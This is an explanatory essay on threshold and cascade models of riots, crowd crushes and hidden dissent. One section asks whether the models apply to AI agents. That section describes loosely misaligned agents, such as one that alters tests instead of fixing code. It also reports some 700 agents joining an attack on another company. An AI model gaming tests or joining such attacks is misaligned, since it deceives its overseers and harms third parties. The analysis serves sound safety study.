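# Threshold models of riots, crowd crushes and leaderless violence, and whether they apply to AI agents

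## What it means for a crowd to do harm without a leader

On the night of 29 October 2022, Halloween crowds filled Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. No organiser had called them there. People entered a sloping alley less than four metres wide from both ends and met in the middle. *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster* (Liang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that those at the back pressed on without knowing what was happening at the front. Shortly after ten o'clock, people began to fall on top of one another. The official toll stood at 159 until 2026, when a special commission recognised three more people, who had helped in the rescue and later died, bringing it to 162 (*Special commission recognizes 2 late firefighters as victims of Itaewon crowd crash*, The Korea Times, 2026).

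Almost everyone in the alley was behaving normally, walking to a bar or back to the station, but together their movements killed more people than most deliberate attacks do. In a riot, some people do mean harm, but many of those who throw stones would never have thrown the first one. In both cases, people who are mostly not extreme produce an extreme outcome. Sociologists and psychologists have tried to explain this for more than a century, and since the 1970s some have used mathematical models of how one person's behaviour depends on what others are already doing.

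### Four meanings of "leaderless"

People who call a crowd leaderless may mean that nobody gave orders, that nobody planned the event, that the participants shared no aim, or that nobody intended harm. A crowd can fit one of these descriptions and none of the others.

A crowd has no commander when nobody directs the other participants. The person who breaks the first window, whom the literature calls the instigator, may set off the violence but is not a commander, because the people who follow have taken no orders and will not necessarily stop if the instigator does.

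People can plan something beforehand without having a commander. For example, word might spread through a town that people will gather outside the jail at nine, and a hundred people might turn up then with nobody in charge. Someone can also take command without a plan, as when a person with a loud voice starts directing a crowd that formed by chance.

Participants share an aim when they want the same result and see themselves as wanting it together. Many crowds have no shared aim. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a set of recommendations for handling disasters, distinguishes crowds whose members see one another as belonging to the same group from crowds of shoppers or travellers, who are only in the same place. *From Mindless Masses to Small Groups* points out that one physical crowd can also contain several psychological crowds. Two sets of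 football supporters in one street, for example, form one physical crowd but have opposed ideas of who "we" are.

Intention is harder to identify, because people can intend their own act without intending the combined result of everyone's acts. Someone who sets fire to a car means to burn it, but may not want the whole street to burn, and might not have lit the match if told that it would. In a very dense crowd, people may not even choose their own movements. By nine that evening in Itaewon, according to the police investigators cited in Oman Observer's *Officials blame negligence for Seoul crowd crush*, people could no longer control the movement of their own bodies.

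The table places four kinds of event on these lines. McPhail and Wohlstein (1983) define a riot as a gathering or demonstration that consists mainly, though not only, of violence against people or property. In a lynching, a group kills someone as punishment for an alleged offence without a lawful trial. In an ethnic riot, members of one ethnic group attack members of another because of their ethnicity. In a crowd crush, the density and pressure of a crowd injure or suffocate people in it.

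| | Commander | Plan | Shared aim | Intention to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot | Usually none | Usually little | In part: many have a common grievance or target, others come to loot or to watch | Yes in many single acts, seldom for the total damage |
| Lynching | Often nobody with formal authority, but sometimes ringleaders | Varies, from a few minutes' talk to a public announcement | Yes: the punishment of a particular person | Yes |
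| Ethnic riot | Varies; organisers stand behind some | Varies | Yes, among the attackers: to hurt or drive out the other group | Yes |
| Crowd crush | None | None | None beyond getting through | None |

Only the crush is leaderless in all four senses. The entries for lynchings and ethnic riots are rough, since individual events differed a good deal and the people involved often have reasons to describe an organised attack as spontaneous. The shared aim in these attacks is easier to see. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of social-psychological studies, concludes that rioters pursue goals and that even violence as repellent as lynching follows a moral logic. Members of such a mob may agree on what they are there to do without having a commander.

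It is best to use "leaderless" only in the narrowest of the four meanings, that no one directs the participants, and to use the words "plan", "aim" and "intention" when discussing those things.

People outside a crowd can be responsible for harm in it even when the crowd has no leader. A police inquiry into the Itaewon crush concluded in early 2023 that officials had correctly expected a huge crowd but failed to prepare effective controls, according to ABC News' *South Korea's parliament approves independent investigation of the devastating 2022 Halloween crush*. *We Might Be Crushed to Death* (Park, 2026) reports the special commission's interim findings that 49 of the 120 police officers in the area were narcotics detectives and that no mobile unit was there for crowd control. The commission also found that police dispatched nobody in response to eleven emergency calls, the earliest of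 which warned that people might be crushed to death. Police had earlier maintained that officers responded to four of the calls, and Liang and colleagues, writing before the commission reported, also described deployments after several of them. The commission still has witnesses to question.

### From the crowd mind to people who react to one another

One explanation of how ordinary people do terrible things together is that the crowd changes them. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer of popular science, gave this idea its best-known form in *Psychologie des Foules* (1895, translated as *The Crowd*). He argued that people in a crowd lose their conscious personality and merge into a collective mind that is emotional, credulous and less intelligent than its members are separately. Their numbers make them feel invincible, and anonymity takes away their sense of responsibility. Feelings then spread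 by contagion, and each member becomes as suggestible as a person under hypnosis. Le Bon thought a crowd could be heroic or criminal, depending on what someone suggested to it, and he applied the theory to juries and parliaments as well as mobs.

Le Bon thought these suggestions nearly always came from a leader. In his view, any gathering of people instinctively puts itself under a chief, and without one it loses its cohesion. His example was a strike of omnibus workers in Paris, which ended as soon as the authorities arrested the two men directing it.

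In *A critique of the crowd psychological heritage in early sociology, classic phenomenology*, Thonhauser (2022) finds little evidence for the crowd mind, or for what he calls the disease model of emotion, in which feelings spread like an infection, without people noticing or resisting. He also stresses Le Bon's politics. Le Bon published *The Crowd* between a book that ranked the races and a book against socialism, and its picture of the masses supported the same belief in a natural hierarchy. Thonhauser is a philosopher tracing the history of an idea, and he relies on earlier book-length studies for much of the case against the crowd mind.

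After the Second World War, the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues introduced the term "de-individuation" for a weakening of restraint in people who are anonymous in a group. Stott (2026), in *Crowd psychology and the politics of co-production*, regards this as a new name for Le Bon's idea of anonymity, and objects that the early work assumed the loss of restraint instead of testing it. Stott favours a rival account, the social identity approach, which holds that people in a crowd do not lose their identity but may shift from a personal one to a shared one with its own norms.

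In a different tradition, the crowd does not change the individual. Floyd Allport, an American psychologist of the 1920s, argued that crowds bring together people who already lean towards the same behaviour, so a violent crowd reveals its members' existing violent dispositions. In the 1950s, the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian took a middle position, proposing that people in a confusing situation work out new norms on the spot and then follow them. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Collective Behavior* illustrates this with survivors of Hurricane Katrina, who took the supplies they needed while outsiders saw looting.

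These theories tend to explain a crowd's behavior by something most of its members shared, whether a collective mind, a disposition or a norm. In the 1970s several researchers dropped that assumption. Among them, McPhail and others called in 1972 for research on what people actually do inside gatherings. A decade later, McPhail and Wohlstein cited several scholars who held that the members of a gathering very rarely all do the same thing at once.

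The economist Thomas Schelling placed pennies and dimes on a checkerboard to stand for two groups of residents. A coin moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Each move sets off others, and the board can end up sharply divided even when every resident would be content in a mixed neighbourhood and none wanted the division. Schelling first set out the model in a 1969 memorandum, according to VoxEU's *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive*, and later worked on a more general model of critical mass, in which what each person does depends on how many others are doing it. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists applause, jaywalking, bank runs and revolutions among its proposed applications.

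The sociologist Mark Granovetter applied this way of thinking to riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He dismissed talk of crowds stripping away the veneer of civilisation as "crude psychologizing". The people in his model are rational and keep their own preferences throughout, but they differ in their threshold, the number or share of others who must already be acting before they join. He warned that we cannot safely infer individuals' dispositions from the crowd's behaviour, because that behaviour also depends on how their preferences combine. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, describe the change as a shift from the average level of interest in a group to how interest is distributed within it.

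Granovetter acknowledged the main limit of his threshold model, which is that it takes people's preferences as given and does not explain where they come from. Hatred, grievance and propaganda have already shaped those preferences by the point where the model starts. Because the model is also a theory of decisions, it suits someone choosing whether to join a riot much better than it suits a crush, where people have lost the power to choose.

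### Why the question arises for AI agents

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text in reply to text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands on a computer, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. After each action it receives the result and chooses the next action, and it can continue for hours. A company can run thousands of agents at once, many of them copies of the same model, and each agent may be able to see what others have done through shared files or message boards.

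Researchers call an agent misaligned when it acts against its developers' wishes. A loosely misaligned agent does so only sometimes, and has no single goal that it pursues in every context. For example, an agent asked to repair a program until it passes a set of tests might alter the tests instead. The same agent might answer medical questions carefully and follow every rule when it handles someone's email. If it instead had a constant hidden goal, its behaviour in all three tasks would serve that goal, even where it looked obedient. "Loosely" describes how consistent the misbehaviour is, and a single lapse can still be serious.

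The distinction matters because some people argue that only an AI system with one goal across contexts could cause a catastrophe. They reason that harm on the largest scale takes many steps and that people will try to stop it along the way. Only a system with one goal would keep working toward the same end, waiting when it had to and resuming when it could. Agents that misbehave occasionally, in no particular direction, would cause scattered faults that people can find and repair. Anyone who accepts this argument and thinks present agents are loosely misaligned at worst has a reason to regard catastrophe as remote.

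Rioters can do damage together without sharing a lasting destructive goal. Most were doing something else that morning and will be back at work the following week. For a few hours their acts line up because each act changes what the next person sees, and together they do damage that few would have attempted alone. If AI agents respond to one another in a similar way, many small, unconnected failings might add up to something that looks coordinated from outside. This possibility became less hypothetical in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined a single attack on another company.

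The strength of the counterexample depends on the kind of crowd. A leaderless lynch mob does little to weaken the argument, because its members pursue one goal together, if only briefly. A crush has no common goal, but it kills through the pressure of bodies in a narrow space, so it is weak evidence about software, which has no bodies. The most important cases are riots in which people with different motives join because others have joined.

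Even a good human example would not fully match AI agents. Rioters fear arrest, recognise some of the people around them and differ widely in what it would take for them to join in. Copies of one model may hardly differ at all, and it is unclear whether that would prevent a cascade or draw every copy into it. Riots also end, and none has come near the scale of disaster that the argument about AI concerns. The comparison with crowds therefore leaves open whether seeing others break a rule makes an AI agent more likely to break it, and whether harm that spread this way could become catastrophic before anyone stopped it.

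## Granovetter's threshold model

Granovetter's model covers choices between two options, where the value of each option to a person depends on how many others have chosen it. His running example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join. A person's threshold is the level of participation at which they begin to think the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks.

Granovetter's thresholds range from zero for instigators to 100% for people who would not join under any circumstances. Fear, anger, politics and respectability can all affect a person's threshold, so two people may have the same threshold for different reasons.

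A threshold is also different from a moral opinion. Granovetter cites interviews by the sociologist David Matza with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law or particularly want to. They joined in because they would have lost standing in the group if they had held back once others started. Their thresholds for stealing cars were low even though their norms were against it.

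Some earlier researchers had modelled crowds with game theory, often by treating each person as one player and everybody else as the other player. That works only if everyone has the same preferences. Granovetter's model allows people to have different preferences and to act one after another. Its drawback is that a threshold specifies only when a person will act, not how much that person likes the final outcome.

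### From thresholds to the size of a riot

Write F(x) for the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) for the share rioting after t rounds. If 60% are rioting now, the rioters in the next round will be exactly the people with thresholds of 60% or less. So

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

Applying the rule repeatedly from r(0) = 0 gives the size of the riot. In the basic model nobody goes home, so participation grows until it reaches the first level where F(r) = r. At this equilibrium, everyone whose threshold the riot has reached is already in it, and everyone else is waiting for more people to join.

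A graph gives the same answer. The horizontal axis shows thresholds, F(x) is a rising curve, and the diagonal is the line y = x. A vertical line from the present level of rioting to the curve gives the next round's level. A horizontal line from that point to the diagonal gives the new position on the horizontal axis, and the process repeats. The steps climb as long as the curve is above the diagonal, and they end where the two first meet.

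The slope of the curve at that meeting point, F'(r), determines whether the equilibrium is stable. Suppose a few extra people, a share e of the crowd, join on a whim. In the next round, the excess over the equilibrium is about F'(r) × e. If the slope is below 1, the excess shrinks towards zero over later rounds, but if the slope is above 1, the excess grows and the riot moves towards another equilibrium. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, applies this test and describes a borderline case, a very large crowd with perfectly even thresholds. The curve then lies along the diagonal, so its slope is 1 everywhere and every level of participation is an equilibrium.

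### A riot of 100 and a riot of one

Granovetter's best-known example is very close to that borderline. A hundred people are milling around in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, one a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins too, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

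If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot first. The riot then has one participant instead of 100, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small for any survey of the crowd to detect. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them.

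The curve shows why one person matters so much here. When k people are rioting in the original crowd, k + 1 people have thresholds of k or less, so the curve is above the diagonal by exactly one person at every level. Swapping one person brings the curve down to the diagonal at a single point, where the riot stops. The second crowd is still volatile, because if any bystander threw a stone by accident, there would be two rioters, the people with threshold 2 would join, and everyone else would follow.

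### Two crowds with the same average

Since the evenly spaced crowd is artificial, Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 in a crowd of 100. He varied only the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds are spread. As the standard deviation rises, the equilibrium number of rioters at first increases slowly to about six. Just past a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. As the standard deviation rises further, the number declines towards 50, because half the crowd has thresholds below zero and the other half has thresholds too high to be reached.

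Maggistro, Pellizzari and colleagues (2021), in *Dangerous tangents*, recomputed the example and confirmed that the jump comes at a standard deviation of about 12.2, with 6.2% of the crowd rioting just before it. The table applies Granovetter's rule to two crowds with a mean threshold of 25, one with a standard deviation below that point and one above it.

| Round | Share rioting, standard deviation 12 | Share rioting, standard deviation 13 |
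|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 16% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 45% |
| 12 | 4.0% | Nearly 100% |

In the early rounds, it would be hard to tell which crowd is the dangerous one. Between rounds 3 and 5, the second riot grows by little more than one percentage point a round and seems about to stall. Then it speeds up, and almost half the crowd joins between rounds 10 and 11.

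Below the critical standard deviation, the curve crosses the diagonal three times. With a standard deviation of 10, Maggistro and colleagues find stable equilibria near zero and near 100%, and an unstable one at about 15%. Increasing the standard deviation raises the lower part of the curve until, at the critical value, the two lower crossings merge and the curve just touches the diagonal there. Above that value, the curve stays above the diagonal at that point, and the riot grows until almost everyone has joined.

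Granovetter admitted that he saw no obvious sociological explanation for such a sudden change. The typical member of the crowd is the same as before, and there are only a few more people with very low thresholds and a few more just above them to follow. Maggistro and colleagues imagine an agitator who pays to widen the spread of thresholds, which doesn't require making people keener to riot on average. If the agitator spends just enough to reach the critical point, about six in every hundred people riot. Spending slightly more makes nearly everyone riot.

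### How special the even spacing is

Real crowds do not have exactly one person at each threshold. If 100 people instead each draw a threshold independently and at random from 0 to 99, with every value equally likely, the crowd is on average the same as before. But Granovetter calculated that 37% of such crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half of these crowds will therefore produce either no riot or a riot of one person.

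All 100 people in the crowd will join the riot only if, for every k from 1 to 100, at least k people have thresholds below k. At least one person must have a threshold below 1, at least two must have thresholds below 2, and so on. If fewer than k people have thresholds below k, the riot can never grow to k people, no matter how many others would join a larger riot. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give an equivalent condition for a crowd of any size in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*.

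If two people are each randomly assigned a threshold of 0 or 1, the chance that both join the riot is three in four. Of the four possible draws, only the one in which both have a threshold of 1 fails to produce a full riot.

For larger crowds, the count comes from a classic parking puzzle. A hundred drivers go down a one-way street with 100 spaces. Each driver takes a favourite space if it is free, or else the next free one after it. All of them find a place exactly when, for every k from 1 to 100, at least k drivers prefer one of the first k spaces. This is the same as the riot condition, with preferred spaces in place of thresholds.

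Now bend the street into a circle and add a 101st space, which drivers may also choose as their favourite. Everybody finds a place and one space stays empty. By symmetry, each of the 101 spaces is equally likely to be the empty one. The original street works exactly when the added space stays empty, which is true for one in 101 of the 101¹⁰⁰ possible lists of favourites. That leaves 101⁹⁹ successful lists. There are 100¹⁰⁰ ways for 100 people to draw thresholds from 0 to 99, so the chance that all of them riot is

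101⁹⁹ / 100¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027, or about 2.7%.

The chance of a full riot in a crowd of n people is close to 2.72/n, so it falls as the crowd grows. For a thousand people, it is about 0.27%.

Granovetter concluded that two cities with identical populations could have different histories of rioting purely because of who happened to gather on which day. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one gathering will probably have no large riot, while a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one. Someone comparing the two cities might search for a grievance that explains the difference and find none.

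### Exact results for finite crowds

The rule r(t+1) = F(r(t)) is exact for an infinitely large crowd, or for one whose thresholds match F perfectly. In June 2026, Fontanari derived the probability of every possible riot size in a crowd of N people with one guaranteed instigator. The chance that the riot stops at exactly k people is

P(k) = C(N−1, k−1) × Q(k) × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N−k).

The first factor is the number of ways to choose k − 1 recruits from the other N − 1 people. Q(k) is the chance that those recruits' thresholds let them all join in an unbroken chain. The last factor is the chance that everyone else's threshold is too high for them to join.

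Q(k) is the difficult part. In a November follow-up, *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, Fontanari (2026) explains that the parking count gives an exact answer when every threshold is equally likely. The chance that everybody joins is then exactly 1/N, or 1% for 100 people. This is lower than 2.7%, even though an instigator is now certain to be there, because the other 99 people in effect draw thresholds from 1 to 100, and anyone who draws 100 will never join. The chance that nobody draws 100 is 37%, and 37% of 2.7% is 1%.

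The average share of a crowd of N people that ends up rioting is roughly √(π/2N), or about 12.5% of a crowd of 100 and 1.25% of a crowd of 10,000. A single instigator therefore sets off more people in the larger crowd (about 125 on average, compared with 13), but a much smaller share of it.

As the crowd grows, full riots become rare far more quickly if thresholds tend to be high. For example, F(x) = x² raises the average threshold from a half to two-thirds of the crowd. By Fontanari's formula, the chance of a near-total riot then shrinks roughly as e^(−0.31N), which is below one in a trillion for 100 people.

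Fontanari also worked out what the crowd looks like in the rare cases when a large riot happens. If the population normally has too few people with low thresholds to sustain a riot, the recruits' thresholds are almost evenly spaced, with just enough people at each level to keep the riot going. If low thresholds are plentiful, the recruits have the usual mix of thresholds. Even spacing is thus the least unlikely way for a riot to spread through a population that would ordinarily stop it. This gives Granovetter's artificial crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, some theoretical interest, because it has the minimum number of people at each level needed to sustain a full riot.

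The November paper also corrects the June one. In June, Fontanari assumed that the order of recruitment stops mattering in a very large crowd, so that it is enough for k people to have thresholds below k/N. But k such people may still leave a gap among the lowest thresholds, and Fontanari shows that avoiding all the gaps can be exponentially unlikely in itself. The average of √(π/2N) still holds because it did not depend on that assumption.

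Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) let a fixed share of the crowd, rather than a single person, act as instigators from the start. Their paper, *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, has the same title as Fontanari's June paper. In their main example, everyone else's thresholds follow a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution centred on one half. In an infinite crowd, the tipping point is then one instigator in every nine people. With slightly fewer instigators, the riot stops at or just below a quarter of the crowd, but with slightly more, everyone joins.

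When a finite crowd starts at the tipping point, chance determines how many people join. As crowds grow, the outcomes approach an even split in which half the crowds stall with about a quarter of their people joining and half reach everyone. The average is five-eighths, but hardly any crowd stops near that level. Chance cancels out in large crowds that start away from the tipping point, but it still matters at the tipping point, however large the crowd. The outcomes approach the even split so slowly that Ishikawa and Fontanari still found a clear difference from the theoretical limit in simulations of ten million people. The range of instigator shares over which chance matters narrows as 1/√N for a crowd of N people, so a very large crowd has to start very close to the tipping point for chance to decide the outcome.

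### People who do not act exactly on cue

So far everyone has joined at precisely their threshold and never a moment earlier. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this with a probability. If a person's threshold is T and the present level of participation is L, both in percent, the probability of taking part in the next round is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))).

The number m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. At m = 0.2, the value used in most of the simulations, a person whose threshold is exactly met has a 50% chance of joining. The chance falls to about 12% if the threshold is 10 points too high, and to about 2% if it is 20 points too high. People who have joined can also leave, by the same formula. Averaged over all distances from the threshold, people break the strict threshold rule about 3% of the time.

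Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at Granovetter's critical point, where thresholds have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With strict thresholds, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot died out in the rest. With the small amount of randomness, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 rounds. A strict threshold with a flat 3% error rate gave much the same result as the smooth formula, so the difference came from the randomness, not the smoothness.

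As with the accidental stone, a chance act can restart a stalled riot. When people follow their thresholds exactly, a riot that is one or two people short of the next threshold stops for good. If their behaviour is slightly random, somebody soon joins anyway, and people with higher thresholds then respond as usual. This is more likely in larger crowds. With 1,000 people, everyone was rioting within ten rounds, while crowds of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. Randomness in individual behaviour therefore made the outcome less sensitive to exactly who was present.

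Randomness in people's decisions makes some crowds less predictable. If everyone follows their threshold strictly, a crowd with too few instigators never riots. With randomness, some of these crowds riot and others do not. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation, and suggest that it may help to explain political surprises such as the Arab Spring. In their simulations, people dropping out by mistake never stopped a riot that would otherwise have succeeded. This asymmetry probably depends on people's errors being independent. A cloudburst or a frightening rumour could make many people hesitate at once, which the simulations did not include.

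### What a riot reveals about the rioters

The main lesson of the model is Granovetter's warning against inferring people's dispositions from a crowd's behaviour. Macy and Evtushenko give an extreme example. In one group, everyone would join as soon as one other person acted, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the average person would join only after about 50 others, yet everyone riots. Anyone judging by the results would wrongly conclude that the second group was more willing to riot.

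Granovetter applied the same reasoning to lynch mobs. People in a mob may arrive already willing to take part if enough others do, and that willingness may stay the same throughout while only their behaviour changes. He offered this as a possibility suggested by the model and had no data on lynchings. It would not excuse the participants, because they would still have been willing to kill under those conditions.

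The randomness in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations somewhat weakens the case against inferring people's dispositions from what a crowd does. In a large crowd of slightly erratic people, small gaps in the distribution of thresholds matter less, and the general level of interest in joining predicts the outcome better. The inference is therefore most misleading for small groups and for crowds near a tipping point.

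### Schelling's critical mass

Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from Schelling's models of segregation, where a resident's threshold is the point at which they move out. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling briefly discussed such choices between two options in a 1973 article on subjects including hockey helmets and daylight saving, and set out the critical mass model in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* in 1978, the year of Granovetter's article. Herbert Simon had studied a related question in 1954, whether publishing an election forecast could change the result it predicts.

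Schelling looked for every level at which participation could settle, and his main finding was that there may be several. Granovetter asked which level a crowd would reach if nobody had yet acted, and this led him to the sudden jump. The unstable equilibrium, or critical mass, links the two approaches. In the bell-curve crowd with a standard deviation of 10, it is about 15%. If people are free to leave, participation below that level falls back towards zero, and participation above it grows by itself until nearly everyone has joined.

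### Where the model stops working

The basic model assumes that thresholds stay fixed, that everybody sees everybody, and that nobody leaves. Granovetter discussed all of these simplifications himself.

Granovetter thought a person's riot threshold depends on the situation and can differ from one event to the next. The model requires only that it stay fixed until the crowd reaches equilibrium. If police arrive in force, many thresholds may rise at once, though some people may become more eager to fight. The curve F then changes during the riot, and a prediction based on the old curve no longer holds.

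The model assumes that everyone can see everyone else, which fits a crowd in a single square much better than a riot across a city. The 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles, for example, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. People also pay more attention to some participants than to others. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often ended with a single rioter. People can also misjudge how many others are involved, especially if those who have acted keep it quiet, so many thresholds may have been passed without anyone knowing.

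If people can leave, participation may never settle. Granovetter's example is a cautious person who joins when half the crowd is rioting but goes home when the share passes 90%, fearing that so large a riot will bring reprisals. With enough people like this, participation can rise and fall indefinitely.

Thresholds are also hard to measure before anyone has acted. Afterwards we can count how many others had acted before each person did, but a model fitted to those counts will match any outcome. Testing the model requires predicting the thresholds from other data. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to relate the women's thresholds to their characteristics, then predicted uptake in the other five. The threshold model was less accurate than standard methods when the characteristics explained less than half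 of the variation in thresholds. When they explained more than half, it was far more accurate, and many predictions were almost exactly right. Granovetter advised caution because some of those characteristics could not have been measured before the period Dozier was trying to predict.

The model explains little when people are not responding to one another. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber, in which people in a street put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Nearly all of them are responding to the rain, but some feel the first drops sooner or mind them more, so the umbrellas go up one after another. A record of the times could look much like a cascade.

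## Why people join when others do, and whom they can see

People with the same threshold may be influenced by others' participation for different reasons, and what would make the crowd go home depends on those reasons.

One reason people join when others do is safety in numbers. Suppose the police can arrest 20 people in an evening and pick them at random. Each person then has a 50% chance of arrest in a riot of 40, and a 5% chance in a riot of 400. Someone who will accept a 10% risk joins once they would be the 200th rioter, so their threshold is 199. If the police could make 40 arrests, the same person's threshold would be 399.

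Other people's acts can also change someone's sense of what is permitted. A man may hold back from looting a shop because he worries more about his neighbours' contempt than about arrest, and that worry fades when he sees them looting too. Three people he knows may therefore influence him more than a hundred strangers.

The other two reasons concern what people learn from watching a crowd. They may learn about the situation, such as whether it is safe to act, or about what the people around them have really thought all along.

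### Information cascades

Two papers published in 1992 showed how people who reason sensibly from one another's choices can all make the same mistake. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Abhijit Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of them have private information that B is better. The one person whose information favours A happens to choose first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, leaving only the general opinion, so the second person also picks A. Everyone else does the same, and the better restaurant stays empty.

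Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an informational cascade. The same idea applies to riots. Suppose people in a square are wondering whether the police have orders to hold back, and both answers are equally likely. Each person has one private hint, such as a text from a friend, which is right two times in three. They decide in turn whether to join. Everyone sees the decisions but not the hints, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint.

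Anna's hint is that the police will hold back, so she joins. Ben has the same hint and joins too. Carla's hint is that the police will charge. She can work out that Anna and Ben both had favourable hints, since either would otherwise have stayed out. Two hints outweigh one, so she joins despite her own. Dan sees three rioters, but he learns nothing from Carla's choice because she would have joined whatever her hint was. He is in the same position Carla was, and so is everyone after him.

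Anna's and Ben's hints together make the odds four to one that the police will hold back, and the odds stay there however many people join. The first two people both have correct hints with probability 4/9 and both have wrong hints with probability 1/9. Otherwise their hints cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or 20%. If 100 people pooled their hints and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

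A cascade can also keep everyone at home if the first two people stay out. Harris and Topaz (2026) point out in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* that a little public information can break a cascade. In the example, a public report that the police are about to charge, no more reliable than one person's hint, cuts the odds to two to one. The next person with an unfavourable hint then has even odds and stays out. A crowd that relies on safety in numbers is harder to stop this way, because 400 rioters do protect one another from a police force that can arrest only 20. Real information cascades may also be harder to break than the model suggests, since people who don't realise that Carla was copying will grow more confident with each new rioter.

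### Hidden dissent

The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's real preferences in public because of social pressure. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989), he applied it to revolutions. People who secretly oppose a regime weigh the discomfort of pretending against the danger of being seen to dissent. The danger falls as more people dissent openly, so each person has a threshold. Because they hide their views, even the regime's opponents may not know how many they are. A small public protest can then set off a revolution that nobody expected. Afterwards the revolution looks inevitable, partly because former supporters have good reason to say they were opponents all along.

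Researchers can estimate how many people hide an opinion by comparing what people say when asked directly with answers that conceal their individual opinions. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, did this with university students in Hong Kong in 2016. Of 790 students asked directly, 22% supported violence in pursuit of the city's political rights. Another 786 students saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Their totals implied that support for violence was about 17 percentage points higher than the direct answers showed. The same method found no significant gap in support for independence or dislike of the Chinese Communist Party. Many students thus hid their support for violence, the opinion most relevant to a riot, even though students were open about other quite radical opinions.

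### Do more participants always attract more?

For all four of these reasons, joining becomes more attractive as more people take part. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Actions are strategic substitutes if others' participation makes joining less attractive, as when someone who wants a protest to succeed stays home because they think enough people are already going. Most recent models of protest assume complements, and a 2016 review of them even said that complementarity characterises mass protests.

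Cantoni and colleagues tested the assumption on Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march of 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and to guess what percentage of the other participants planned to. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. Those whose guesses had been too low then expected about 4.5 percentage points more of the others to march, and those whose guesses had been too high expected about 9.5 points fewer. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

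| Earlier guess | Told the true figure? | Students | Share who marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 288 | 3.5% |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | No | 113 | 0.9% |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 7.3% |

In both groups, turnout moved in the opposite direction to expectations. Overall, a student who expected attendance to be one percentage point higher was about 0.55 points less likely to march. But these percentages are based on very few marchers, since only 37 of the 1,234 students went, including one of the 113 who had guessed high and weren't told the truth. The result for those who had guessed low is only weakly significant.

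Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations. Students may have left the effort to others once they thought the march would be big enough. They also believed that a bigger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to bring a violent crackdown, which is the reverse of safety in numbers. Finally, marching in a small crowd may be a better way to show commitment. Among the marchers, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they thought had friends with more extreme views.

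If people respond like this, a cascade cannot start. With a response of −0.55, a rumour that raised expected turnout by 10 marchers per hundred people would lead about 5.5 fewer per hundred to march. When people heard about that drop, about 3 per hundred would rejoin, and each later change would be smaller. This is only an illustration, since Cantoni and colleagues warn against taking the exact figure too literally and think the effect could reverse at another level of turnout.

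Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, object that the experiment may have mismeasured students' beliefs. Students earned a bonus if their guess was within two percentage points of the true figure, so the best guess was the figure they thought most likely (the mode), not the average of all the figures they thought possible (the mean). A student might think 14% the most likely turnout but see some chance of a very large one, making their mean 27%. On learning that the true figure was 17%, they would raise their guess while their mean fell. If they then stayed at home, they would be responding to a lower expected turnout, as complementarity predicts. Canen and Chakraborty estimate that more than a third of the students would have changed their mean in the opposite direction to their guess.

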